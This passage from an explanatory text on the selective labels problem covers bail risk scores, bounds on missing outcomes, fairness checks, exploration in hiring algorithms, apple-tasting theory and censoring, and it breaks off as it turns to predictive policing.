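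A feedback loop forms when the score influences who goes free and its developers later refit it on the results. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies this influence through a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. If developers then refit the score, many of the outcomes in their data will come from defendants whom the old score favoured.

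This loop is slow because most risk scores are fixed formulas that developers seldom update. In their review of research on such tools, *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one criminal justice body that used a more advanced machine-learning model, Pennsylvania's parole board. In bail, selective labels matter sooner when someone uses the records to decide whether a model is better than a judge.

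### What the judge saw

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, with the same age, charge and criminal record. In court, 50 seem calm and 50 seem agitated. If all were released, 10% of the calm defendants and 50% of the agitated ones would reoffend, 30 people in total. The judge releases only the calm defendants, and 5 of them reoffend. The reoffending rate in the court's records is 10% for this kind of file, but the true rate is 30%. The judge's decisions depended on agitation, which the files don't record, so the labels are missing not at random.

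Comparing a model with the judge on these records favours the model. An analyst who applies the 10% rate to the 50 detained defendants will conclude that jailing them prevented 5 offences, when it actually prevented 25.

Suppose the court now replaces the judge with a model trained on these records, which releases anyone whose estimated risk is below 20%. The model releases the next 100 defendants with this file, and 30 reoffend. Developers retrain it on the new cases, the estimate rises to 30%, and from then on the model detains everyone with this file, including the calm half who would rarely reoffend. The new estimate is correct on average, but it leads to worse decisions than the judge's because retraining cannot separate two groups whose files are the same.

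All of this assumes the judge was right that agitation predicts reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish informative facts that the data lack, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner. If agitated and calm defendants reoffended equally often, the records would be accurate and the judge would be detaining half of these people for no good reason.

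Judges seem to respond to both relevant and irrelevant details that the data omit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Angelova and colleagues, who found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova's team then collected details from case reports that the algorithm had lacked. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. The sample had only 62 judges.

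### Five ways to fill the gap

Developers who train a model on bail records must decide how to handle the detained defendants. Steging and Zbiegień tried five methods, each with three kinds of model, to predict missed court dates in the Pennsylvania data. The table shows their methods applied to the 100 identical files, with reoffending as the outcome.

| Treatment of detained defendants | Assumption | Estimated risk (true value 30%) |
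|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label | They would have behaved as well if released | 5% |
| Count detention as failure | The judge was right every time | 55% |
| Leave them out | They resemble the released | 10% |
| Leave them out and reweight the released | The file contains everything that affected the decision | 10% |
| Copy the outcomes of similar released defendants | Similar files mean similar behaviour | 10%, or 5% if each takes the commonest outcome |

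None of the five gives 30%. Reweighting changes nothing here because all the files are the same, so every released defendant gets the same weight. Reweighting also barely changed the predictions in the Pennsylvania data. The other treatments did change them, and switching between treatments changed them more than switching between kinds of model.

Steging and Zbiegień do not recommend any of the five treatments. They warn that counting detention as failure creates a self-fulfilling loop, because the model learns to repeat past detentions and its predictions then seem to justify new ones. Defendants also cannot contest a label for something they never had the chance to do. The two most extreme treatments can still be useful together as lower and upper limits. In the example, these limits are 5% and 55%, and they cannot be narrowed without further information.

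### Using the most lenient judge

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Defendants whom a strict judge would have detained therefore go free when they happen to come before a lenient one, and their outcomes enter the records. *The Selective Labels Problem* turned this into a way of testing a model, called contraction. To find out how a model would perform if it released, say, 70% of defendants, the analyst does the following:

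1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take that judge's whole caseload.
2. Keep the defendants this judge released, since their outcomes are on record.
3. Rank them by the model's risk score.
4. Remove the riskiest ones until the number left equals 70% of the caseload.
5. Count the people left who reoffended, and divide by the whole caseload.
6. Compare this failure rate with that of judges who release about 70% of their own defendants.

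Suppose the most lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 people, of whom 18 reoffend. The analyst removes the 20 released people with the highest risk scores, leaving 70. If 10 of the 18 reoffenders are among those removed, 8 remain, and the model's failure rate is 8% of all cases heard. If another judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants and 12 reoffend, the model has done better, with four fewer reoffenders per 100 cases. The analyst doesn't have to guess what detained people would have done, because the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

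Contraction cannot test a model at a higher release rate than the most lenient judge's, and it relies on one judge's caseload, which may be small. It also assumes the model would have detained the 10 people whom that judge detained. If it would have released some of them, the result wrongly credits the model with the judge's decisions to detain them.

Lenient judges' records can also show how far off a recorded rate is. Suppose a second judge hears 100 defendants with the identical file and releases all 50 calm ones and 40 of the agitated ones. Of these 90, 25 (28%) reoffend. Since only 10 outcomes are missing, the true rate must lie between 25% and 35%. The strict judge's records gave a range of 5% to 55%. Chen and colleagues prove the lower limit in general, and it is tightest when it comes from the most lenient decision maker. An analyst willing to assume more can draw a straight line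 through the two judges' results, 10% at a release rate of 50% and 28% at a release rate of 90%, and extend it to a judge who releases everyone. The line reaches 32%, close to the true 30%.

These comparisons treat judges as if they differed only in strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* examines what happens when judges also differ in how they observe and interpret evidence. A judge who releases more people overall may still be harsher towards some kinds of defendant, in which case the people that judge releases are not just those a stricter judge would release plus some others. The paper shows that the standard condition for such research can fail. That condition is roughly that each defendant has better odds of release with more lenient judges on average.

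### New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known use of judge leniency in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, using only the outcomes of released defendants. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then asked what would have happened if the model had decided who went to jail.

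New York suited the question because cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, and because the law limits judges to considering the risk a defendant poses, which leaves less room for other aims such as punishment. The researchers used the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants. For those defendants, the researchers simulated outcomes under several assumptions about how strongly unrecorded factors had affected the judges' decisions.

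In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but violent crime and every other category fell too. The model could do this while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

The study also found that when strict judges jailed more people than lenient ones, the extra people came from the whole range of predicted risk, not from the top of it. Judges tended to release risky defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. The model used only the file, so whatever these judges added to it, such as their impressions of a defendant's manner, did more harm than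 good on average.

That finding bears on the main objection, that judges may have known something about the people they jailed that the data don't show. In the example with the identical files, the model's apparent advantage came entirely from information only the judge had seen. Kleinberg and colleagues reduce this risk by relying on lenient judges, but they cannot remove it for people whom no judge releases.

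Another objection is that judges may have aims that the model ignores. A judge who jails someone with a low risk of missing court may be worried about violence, or about fairness between races. Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with fewer assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where judges make such mistakes was an improvement whatever their aims, but replacing judges in every case was an improvement only under some assumptions about those aims. The evidence for handing over some decisions is therefore stronger than the headline figures for handing over all of them.

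### Learning from what experts agree on

Lenient judges are no help with defendants whom every judge detains. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the agreement itself as information. Their method works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decision from the recorded features.
2. Among the cases with no outcome, find those where the predicted decision is almost certain, so that nearly any expert would have decided the same way.
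3. Give these cases the label that the decision implies. For a child-abuse hotline, a call that every worker would set aside gets the label "no removal from home".
4. Train the outcome model on the recorded outcomes and the added labels together.

When the experts' agreement reflects real expertise, the model learns something it could not learn from the outcomes. When nobody knows whether the experts are right, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the added cases only to test the model. If its predictions differ from the experts' judgments on cases they all find obvious, it has probably learned too little about that kind of case. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran this test on the Allegheny County hotline calls described earlier.

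A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tests a developed version of the method in simulations. Simulated workers decide which cases to investigate, and only those cases have outcomes for training. The researchers know every outcome, so they can score the models on all cases. Combining expert agreement with recorded outcomes performed best in every simulation except the one designed to make the method fail. Shared bias is the obvious danger, because agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a right one. The researchers varied a bias that the simulated experts shared and measured how often each model correctly cleared women.

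In the identical-files example, the method would do nothing. The judge releases half of these defendants, so nobody can predict the decision from the file, and there is no agreement to learn from. The method is useful when experts agree because of something in the file, and contraction is useful when they disagree.

### Limiting how bad the hidden cases can be

Institutions with neither random assignment nor experts who agree can still calculate a range by assuming a limit on how much the hidden cases differ from the recorded ones. Analysts usually express this limit in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

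*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives the formula. Let p be the rate among recorded cases with certain features, and assume that the odds among hidden cases with the same features differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor of Γ. The hidden rate then lies between p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp). If the recorded rate is 50% and Γ is 2, the hidden rate lies between 33% and 67%. When Γ is 1, the hidden and recorded cases have the same rate, and the labels are missing at random.

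For the identical files, the recorded rate is 10%, so the formula with a Γ of 2 allows hidden rates from 5% to 18%. The true rate among the agitated defendants is 50%, far outside that range. Their odds of reoffending are 1 to 1, compared with 1 to 9 among the calm defendants, so Γ has to be at least 9 for the range to include the true rate. This number can't be worked out from the records, so it has to come from knowledge of how the judge decides or from outcomes collected separately.

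Mansouri's own work is about the average size of a model's largest errors, such as the worst 5%. Selective labels can hide this average completely. Suppose an institution has outcomes for a quarter of its cases, half of them good and half bad. A model that always predicts a good outcome and one that always predicts a bad outcome are then each wrong on half of the known outcomes. If every hidden outcome is good, the average error over the worst half of all cases is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If every hidden outcome is bad, the figures swap.

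Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't remove this ambiguity. In a simulation with Γ set to 2, Mansouri increased the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases. The range that allowed for both sampling error and hidden outcomes narrowed from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to hidden outcomes alone stayed at 0.095.

To test the ranges, Mansouri took LendingClub loans whose repayment was known and hid about 55% of the outcomes, in a pattern corresponding to a Γ of 3. When the analysis assumed a Γ below 2, the estimated ranges never contained the true value. At the correct Γ they contained it in 11 to 14 of 20 trials, and in 19 or 20 once he widened them to allow for sampling error. He also compared models in pairs. Assuming a Γ of 1, the method picked a model as better in all 120 comparisons and was wrong in 16. When he assumed a Γ of 3 and considered only the worst 5% of errors, it picked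 the better model in 37 of 60 comparisons and was inconclusive in the other 23.

When a comparison is undecided, evaluators need more outcomes, and some outcomes are much more useful than others. Mansouri ranks each hidden case by the width of the range for its risk, multiplied by how much the model's error would change depending on the outcome, and divided by the cost of finding the outcome. If the model predicted 50%, its error is the same either way, so finding the outcome doesn't help measure that error, even though the model is least sure about this case. In the loan experiment, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about a fixed model's large errors. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

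In that experiment, Mansouri himself had hidden the loans' real outcomes. A hospital could recover missing outcomes by tracing patients treated elsewhere. A court can't look up what a detained defendant would have done, because it never happened. To find out, the court would have to release similar defendants, and the ranking could at most help it choose which ones.

### Fairness tests on the people who went free

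A common fairness check tests whether a model's false positive rate is the same for each group. Among defendants who would not reoffend, this rate is the share the model labelled high risk. With court records, the check can include only released defendants, so the judge's decisions affect the result.

Suppose two groups each have 80 defendants who would not reoffend. The model labels 40 of them high risk in group A and 20 in group B, so the true false positive rates are 50% and 25%. The judge releases everyone labelled low risk, plus 10 of the 40 labelled high risk in group A and 15 of the 20 in group B. Among released defendants, the false positive rate is then 10 of 50 in group A and 15 of 75 in group B, or 20% in both. The model therefore passes a test that compares these rates, even though it wrongly labels people in group A twice as often. The judge's harsher treatment of group A removed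 more of the model's mistakes from that group's data. A developer who adjusted a model until the rates among released defendants were equal could build in this kind of gap without knowing it.

Differences in judges' leniency offer a way around this too. Economists used the near-random assignment of New York City judges to estimate the average misconduct risk of Black and of white defendants, including those in jail, by extending the pattern across judges as in the straight-line example above. They found that a sophisticated algorithm discriminated against Black defendants even though it did not use race or ethnicity, meaning that it treated defendants differently by race when they would have behaved the same if released. Removing those differences from the algorithm's inputs eliminated the discrimination and made the predictions more accurate, because the correction also dealt with the missing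 outcomes. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that a model could reduce racial disparities, because a model can treat Black defendants better than judges did and still treat them worse than white defendants who pose the same risk.

Published evaluations rarely make such corrections. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that studies of risk scores in the field seldom discuss sampling bias, and that most measure fairness by whether people labelled high risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. Sampling bias may also distort the scores' reported accuracy, typically an AUC between 0.64 and 0.73 for pretrial tools.

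### Randomizing the advice in Dane County

A court can also run an experiment without releasing anyone at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized which cases came with a risk score, while the judge made every decision. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), combines nine factors about age and criminal history and uses a fixed formula to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature without a deposit.

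Because chance determined which cases came with a score, both halves should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Say this share is 70 in every 100. If the judge releases 55 of those 70 on a signature when the score is available and 50 when it isn't, the score spares 5 people in every 100 unnecessary cash bail. The 70 cancels out, so the researchers don't need to know it. They can measure the change in mistakes, but not the total in either half. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would fail if the judge told defendants about the score.

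The analysis covered 1,891 cases. Showing the judge the score raised agreement with the score's recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. It did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The data were interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of the method.

No bail decision in the trial was based on the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only ranges when comparing the score with the judge. The ranges still showed that following the score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, particularly for non-white defendants. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were better unless an unnecessary cash bail was counted as less than about a third as bad as a wrong release. Llama 3, a large language model given the same inputs, was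 also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the New York one, because the two studies tested different tools. The PSA adds up fixed points, while Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a flexible model to New York's own records. The Dane County comparison relies on randomization and few other assumptions, but it comes from one county. The New York study covers far more decisions, but its results depend on assumptions about what people who were never released would have done.

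The judge's independence also helped the researchers. In 357 of the 1,891 cases, the score recommended cash bail but the judge released the defendant on a signature, so the researchers could count how often the recommended cash bail would have been unnecessary. The uncertainty in the ranges came from 159 other cases, in which the score recommended a signature but the judge imposed cash bail, because the records cannot show how those defendants would have behaved if released on a signature. If the judge had agreed with every recommendation, nobody could have used the records to find out that the score was too harsh.

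## Hiring: choosing some candidates in order to learn

Exploration means choosing some candidates in order to learn about them, and it carries much less risk in hiring than in bail decisions. An employer can find out whether it underrated an applicant by interviewing them, whereas a court can find out how a detained defendant would have behaved only by releasing people it considers dangerous. Exploitation means choosing whoever looks best on the current evidence. An employer that only exploits never tests its low estimates, but one that explores too much wastes interviews on people who are unlikely to get the job. Theorists call balancing the two a contextual bandit problem, after a gambler who has to play slot machines to find out which pay best.

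### One firm's job applications

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studies how a Fortune 500 company screens applicants for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, using 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters read each application and rejected 95% of them without meeting the applicant. The rest got a first interview, and about one interviewee in ten joined the firm. The label is whether the applicant received and accepted an offer, and it exists only for people the firm interviewed. Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of applications but under 5% of hires.

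The researchers trained two algorithms on the 2,617 people the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each algorithm then chose among the 39,947 people who applied from 2018 on, picking as many in each month as the recruiters had. Both run the same cycle:

1. Fit a logistic regression to past interviewees, which estimates an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed.
2. Score the next 100 applicants.
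3. Choose the highest scorers for interview.
4. Add their outcomes to the training data and return to step 1.

The algorithms differ only in step 2. The plain model uses the estimated chance as the score. The exploring model adds a bonus that is larger when the estimate is less certain:

score(x) = p(x) + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's features written as a list of numbers, p(x) is the estimated chance of being hired, x̄ is the average of the features, and V measures how much those features varied among past interviewees. The square root is large for applicants whose features are far from the average in ways that are rare in the training data. Rules like this are called upper confidence bound rules because they rank people by an optimistic estimate of their chances instead of the most likely one.

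Suppose the only feature is whether the applicant has a rare degree. Of 2,500 past interviewees, 2,400 had common degrees and 15% of them got jobs. The other 100 had rare degrees and 8 of them got jobs. Dana has a common degree and Lee a rare one. The plain model scores Dana at 15% and Lee at 8%, so Dana gets the interview and the firm learns nothing more about rare degrees. In the exploring model, V is 96, so Dana's bonus is 0.8 points and Lee's is 19.2. Lee now scores 27.2 and Dana 15.8, so Lee gets the interview.

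The bonus for rare degrees shrinks as the firm interviews more people who have them. If the firm interviews 400 more and still hires 8% of them, Lee's score falls to 16.0 and Dana's rises slightly to 16.7, so Dana ranks first. If it hires 20% of the 400 instead, the estimate for rare degrees rises to 17.6%, and people like Lee rank above people like Dana even without a bonus.

The example suggests that the rule explores more than an ordinary upper 95% bound would, although the paper describes the score as one and uses the standard multiplier of 1.96. Eight hires out of 100 leave a margin of about five points, so an ordinary 95% bound for Lee would be 13%, which is below Dana's score. The formula gives a margin of 19 points because it ignores how much yes-or-no outcomes vary. The results that follow therefore come from a rule that explores fairly heavily.

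### More diverse interviews at a small cost in hires

| | Human recruiters | Plain model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The plain model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, and the exploring model raised it to nearly twice their share of applications. The exploring model had no instruction to favour any group, but Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them and their other features were less common. The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the plain model, but both did far better than the recruiters.

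When Li and colleagues used a quota to make the plain model's choices match the make-up of the applicant pool, it did much worse, and the estimated share hired fell to about 10%. They attribute this to timing. Applications arrive continuously, and the quota in effect required one Black or Hispanic interviewee from every batch of 100 applicants, however strong the candidates in that batch were. The exploring model could choose several from one batch and none from the next.

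Using race and sex in a score may breach discrimination law, so the researchers also ran the exploring model without them. Black and Hispanic candidates then received 14% of interviews, still above their share under the recruiters, and the estimated hiring rate fell only a little.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The race and sex of everyone the models chose are on record, but the hiring rates of 32% and 27% are estimates, because the recruiters had rejected many of those people.

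The simplest check covers only applicants who were interviewed. Li and colleagues trained another model to imitate the recruiters, then looked at interviewees on whom it disagreed with the plain model. The firm hired 17% to 20% of those the plain model preferred and 5% to 8% of those the imitation preferred. This comparison uses only real outcomes, but it would be unfair to recruiters whose main skill was screening out very weak applicants before the interview.

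The figures in the table come from inverse propensity weighting, which covers all applicants. The method requires overlap, and the researchers found that everyone the models selected had some chance of being chosen for an interview by the human recruiters. It also requires labels to be missing at random, which is more plausible here than in a courtroom because the recruiters saw little beyond the application form. They did see some details that the data lack, such as the name of a university where the data record only its rank.

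Li and colleagues tested for such unrecorded factors using the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom passed many more applicants than others. If recruiters could spot merit missing from the data, the strictest recruiters' interviewees should have done best. Instead, the lenient recruiters' interviewees did, if anything, slightly better.

The same differences in strictness identify borderline applicants, who get an interview only if a lenient recruiter happens to read their application. Among them, people with high scores from either model were more likely to get the job. Those with high scores from the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high scores from the plain model were less likely to be. This method assumes that strict and lenient recruiters rank applicants in roughly the same order, but not that labels are missing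 at random. It applies only to borderline applicants, so it supports the direction of the results but doesn't confirm the 27% or the 32%.

All of these estimates assume that an applicant's chance of being hired doesn't depend on who else the firm interviews. The firm hired about 230 people from the 2,275 interviews it held from 2018 on. At a rate of 27%, it would have hired more than 600. If it had only about 230 jobs to fill, better screening would have let it hold fewer interviews rather than hire more people.

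The label is also limited because it records what the firm's interviewers decided. If they undervalue some group, exploration will teach the model their judgement rather than the group's ability. Job performance would be a better label, but only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a performance rating. In that small group, applicants whom the algorithms scored higher tended to have better ratings, but applicants whom the recruiters preferred did not.

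### What old records cannot show about exploration

The study replayed old applications, which limits what it can show about learning. If the exploring model chose 50 theatre majors and the recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, the researchers could add only those 5 outcomes to the training data. The estimate for theatre majors would stay uncertain for longer, so their bonus would stay high and the model would keep choosing them. If the 5 were better than the other 45 in ways the data don't record, the estimate would also be too high.

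Neither model showed clear signs of learning over the 16 months. The estimated quality of the plain model's choices seemed to decline while the exploring model's held steady, and by the end the two were almost identical. The estimates were too noisy to distinguish the two models.

Li and colleagues therefore simulated a change for the models to detect, steadily raising the quality of Black applicants until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model soon chose Black applicants almost exclusively. The plain model eventually did the same but took much longer, because it interviewed so few Black applicants. When the researchers lowered a group's quality instead, the exploring model chose far fewer minority applicants. An exploring model therefore gives a group a fair test, but the group's later share of interviews depends on the results.

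### The price of finding out

The theory of apple tasting gives a general idea of how many extra mistakes to expect from exploration. A buyer takes apples one at a time and either bites each one or throws it away. Biting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is throwing away a good one, but the buyer only finds out whether an apple is good by biting it. Theorists measure a learner by its regret, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best fixed rule.

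*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved for this problem. Suppose a learner is told whether every apple is good, bitten or not, and makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. It can be converted into a learner that is told only about the apples it bites and makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average over T apples.

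The square root comes from a trade-off. Suppose the taster bites a random share q of the apples it would otherwise throw away. Those extra bites cause at most qT mistakes. Each wrong rejection goes unnoticed for 1/q apples on average, which adds about M₋/q mistakes. The sum is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T·M₋). With 10,000 apples and M₋ equal to 5, the best share is 2.2%, similar to the 2% to 5% of rejected borrowers that worked in the credit simulations. Total mistakes come to about 450 plus M₊. With a hundred times as many apples, the total is only about ten times as large, so the share of decisions that are mistakes falls as the number of apples grows.

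Some problems are much easier than this. If every kind of apple is good except one, the taster can bite everything until it finds the bad kind, making a single mistake. If at most one kind is good, the taster may make many mistakes. Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule fits the apples perfectly, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays constant, grows with the square root of T or grows in proportion to T. When no rule fits perfectly, as with job applicants, regret grows roughly with the square root of T for any problem that can be learned.

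Unlike the taster, a firm with a stack of applications can choose whom to interview next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses this version of the problem and uses interviewing as an example. Choosing the order makes some problems easier, but mistakes can still grow with the square root of the number of apples. For example, a buyer might have 10,000 apples of 100 kinds, 100 of each, with at most one good kind. Tasting one of every kind leads to about 99 mistakes, but skipping a kind risks throwing away 100 good apples.

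These results describe the worst case and treat both mistakes as equally bad. For an employer, a wasted interview usually does less harm than missing an excellent candidate, so employers have reason to explore more than the formula implies. Lenders have reason to explore less, because a default usually does more harm than turning away someone who would have repaid.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

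An upper confidence bound contains no randomness, so at any given moment two people with the same features get the same decision. Kilbertus and colleagues, who showed why a lender with a fixed cutoff can't recover from a bad start, propose partly random rules instead. Their condition is that every kind of person must have some chance of selection, however small. They prove that an institution meeting this condition can work out the best rule from its own records, using inverse propensity weighting. Approving everyone by coin toss would meet it, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider that too costly or unethical. Instead, a lender could accept everyone who looks safe and give the rest a small chance that depends on their score. Selection need not be random, since accepting every hundredth applicant regardless of score would also work.

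Randomness in choosing whom to interview makes later evaluation easier. Li and colleagues could test their algorithms on old records because recruiters had been inconsistent, interviewing some applicants and rejecting similar ones. A firm that let an exploring model choose its interviewees would lose this overlap unless it filled a few interviews at random.

Small chances of selection also make the estimates unstable, because the few people selected get very large weights and a single outcome can change the next rule a lot. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Throw It Away!* that the same person may therefore get very different decisions from one update to the next. They also use the features of rejected people. A neural network learns a compact description of everyone who applied, and the decision rule learns from that description. In their experiments, the rules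 varied less over time and made better decisions than those from the earlier method.

Institutions that can tolerate few bad outcomes can fix the amount of exploration in advance. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, divide applicants into a region with plenty of recorded outcomes and one with few. Suppose a lender wants at most 10% of approved borrowers to default. It limits defaults to 5% in the first region and approves 100 people there. It can then approve five people from the other region, because even if all five default, at most 10 of the 105 loans will. On two public data sets, one on income and one on German credit, the method accepted a larger share of deserving people in every group, with a small loss in overall performance.

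### Groups a model stops seeing

Without exploration, a group can disappear from the data entirely, like the type B applicants in the lending example. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) calls this censoring, which occurs when every version of a system's model rejects everyone with certain features, so the system never records an outcome for them. Censoring is harmless if all of them would have failed, but the institution cannot know whether they would have.

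The paper lists four causes. The original training data may leave a group out. An institution may tighten its cutoff for a while, such as during a recession, and never see some groups again after loosening it. The population may change, or a feature may stop being available. Finally, inaccurate records can make a group with mostly good outcomes fall below the cutoff. For example, suppose 70 of every 100 people in a group have a good outcome, but the records wrongly mark 40% of those 70 as bad. Only 42 then appear good, and a model that requires a majority rejects the whole group from then on.

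In simulations of eight kinds of population, retraining never ended the censoring, and the models looked better than they were. In one population, the AUC was 0.799 on the recorded cases and 0.679 on everyone.

Random approvals ended the censoring in every simulation, but they work slowly when the group is small. If a lender randomly approves 1% of the people it would otherwise reject, and the censored group makes up 1% of those people, it approves on average one member of the group for every 10,000 such applicants. Institutions can also offer recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. An employer might name a qualification that would get the applicant an interview. Recourse reaches people faster, and it can improve their actual chances of a good outcome if the feature they change affects that outcome. In one population where the features affected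 the outcome, a lottery weighted towards the lowest scores got 21.3% of the censored group approved, recourse 41.6%, and recourse with random approvals 53.0%, compared with 58.6% when there was no censoring.

The simulations assume that every rejected applicant makes the recommended change, so recourse would probably work less well in practice. It also can't help applicants who were rejected because of a feature they can't change.

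### Who pays, and when a lottery is fair

In hiring, exploration mostly takes up the firm's interviewing time, and the explored candidate gets a chance at a job. Exploration can do more harm in lending, where a borrower who was approved as an experiment and then defaults may lose access to credit for years. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* adds that the offer may persuade people that they can afford the loan. Weighting the lottery towards the lowest scores finds censored groups faster, but it puts the harm on the people most likely to default.

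Exploration also takes interviews away from other candidates. At the Fortune 500 firm, the exploring model gave Asian applicants 43% of interviews, compared with 57% under the recruiters. In the version without race and sex, their share rose to 63%. Being Asian was common among applicants, so it reduced the bonus. When the model could no longer use race, Asian applicants' less common education and work histories made them look more distinctive. The bonus's definition of "unusual" thus moved interviews from one group to another for reasons unrelated to who deserved them.

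Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, consider what rejected people are owed. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to something scarce, based on merit, need or desert. If two people have equal claims to one job, a lottery respects both claims by giving each person a real chance, whereas simply picking one ignores the other's claim. Broome extends this to unequal claims, because it would be odd if equal claims required equal chances but a slightly weaker claim earned none. Each person's chance should then be proportional to the strength of their claim. Three candidates for one interview with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%.

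On this view, a lottery is fair to those it rejects if there isn't enough for everyone with a claim and stronger claims get better odds. Tossing a coin between a strong and a weak candidate fails the second condition. Selecting by upper confidence bound also fails, because candidates who narrowly miss out had no chance and the bonus rewards people for being informative. Jain and colleagues do give a reason to favour people with uncertain estimates. A model with little data on people like them may underrate their claims, and if decisions always follow its best guess, the same people bear its errors every time.

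A weighted lottery can lead to fewer hires per interview than choosing the top candidates. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants have a 30% chance of being hired and the rest have 5%. If the employer interviewed the top six, 30% of interviews would lead to a hire. With a lottery weighted by those chances, only about 15% would. An employer who accepts Broome's argument in full may therefore lose half its hires per interview, whereas the exploring model reduced them by about a sixth.

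The case for some randomness is stronger when many employers use similar software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied screening models from one vendor, pymetrics, and found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected for all of them, more than expected by chance. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. If each employer ran its own lottery, one model's mistake would be less likely to cause the same person to be rejected everywhere.

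### Field trials so far

Recent field experiments have compared ways of interviewing applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and AI-led interviews produced 12% more job offers. In *Better Together* (2025), micro1, a company that sells an AI interviewer, randomized about 37,000 applicants for junior developer jobs. Candidates whom recruiters chose using the AI interview passed the final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomized over 3,000 applicants to study interviews that candidates record alone and AI assessment of their answers.

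None of these trials tested a rule that selects people in order to learn about them, so the evidence for exploration in hiring still comes from the replayed records of one firm. The trials are relevant to how much staff time exploration would take. Li and colleagues' firm interviewed one applicant in twenty because each interview took skilled staff away from other work. If software can interview nearly everyone, an employer can collect at least a first-round result for applicants it would once have rejected without an interview. But the label the firm needs is whether the person would do the job well, and it learns that only about the people it hires.

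## Predictive policing: patrols that find crime where they are sent

Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, or who will be involved, so that a department can decide where to send patrols. The best-studied systems forecast places. Police learn about some crimes only because an officer was there to see them, so when patrols add what they find to the records used for the next forecast, they create a feedback loop, as a lender's approvals do.

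Policing differs from lending in two ways. First, police still get records from neighbourhoods they don't patrol, because residents call them, and this weakens the feedback loop. Second, police records list the crimes officers found but leave out the patrols on which they found nothing. A lender that overestimates a group's creditworthiness sees the defaults and lowers its estimate, but a department that overestimates crime in a neighbourhood sends more officers there, and they find more crime.

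### Crimes as aftershocks

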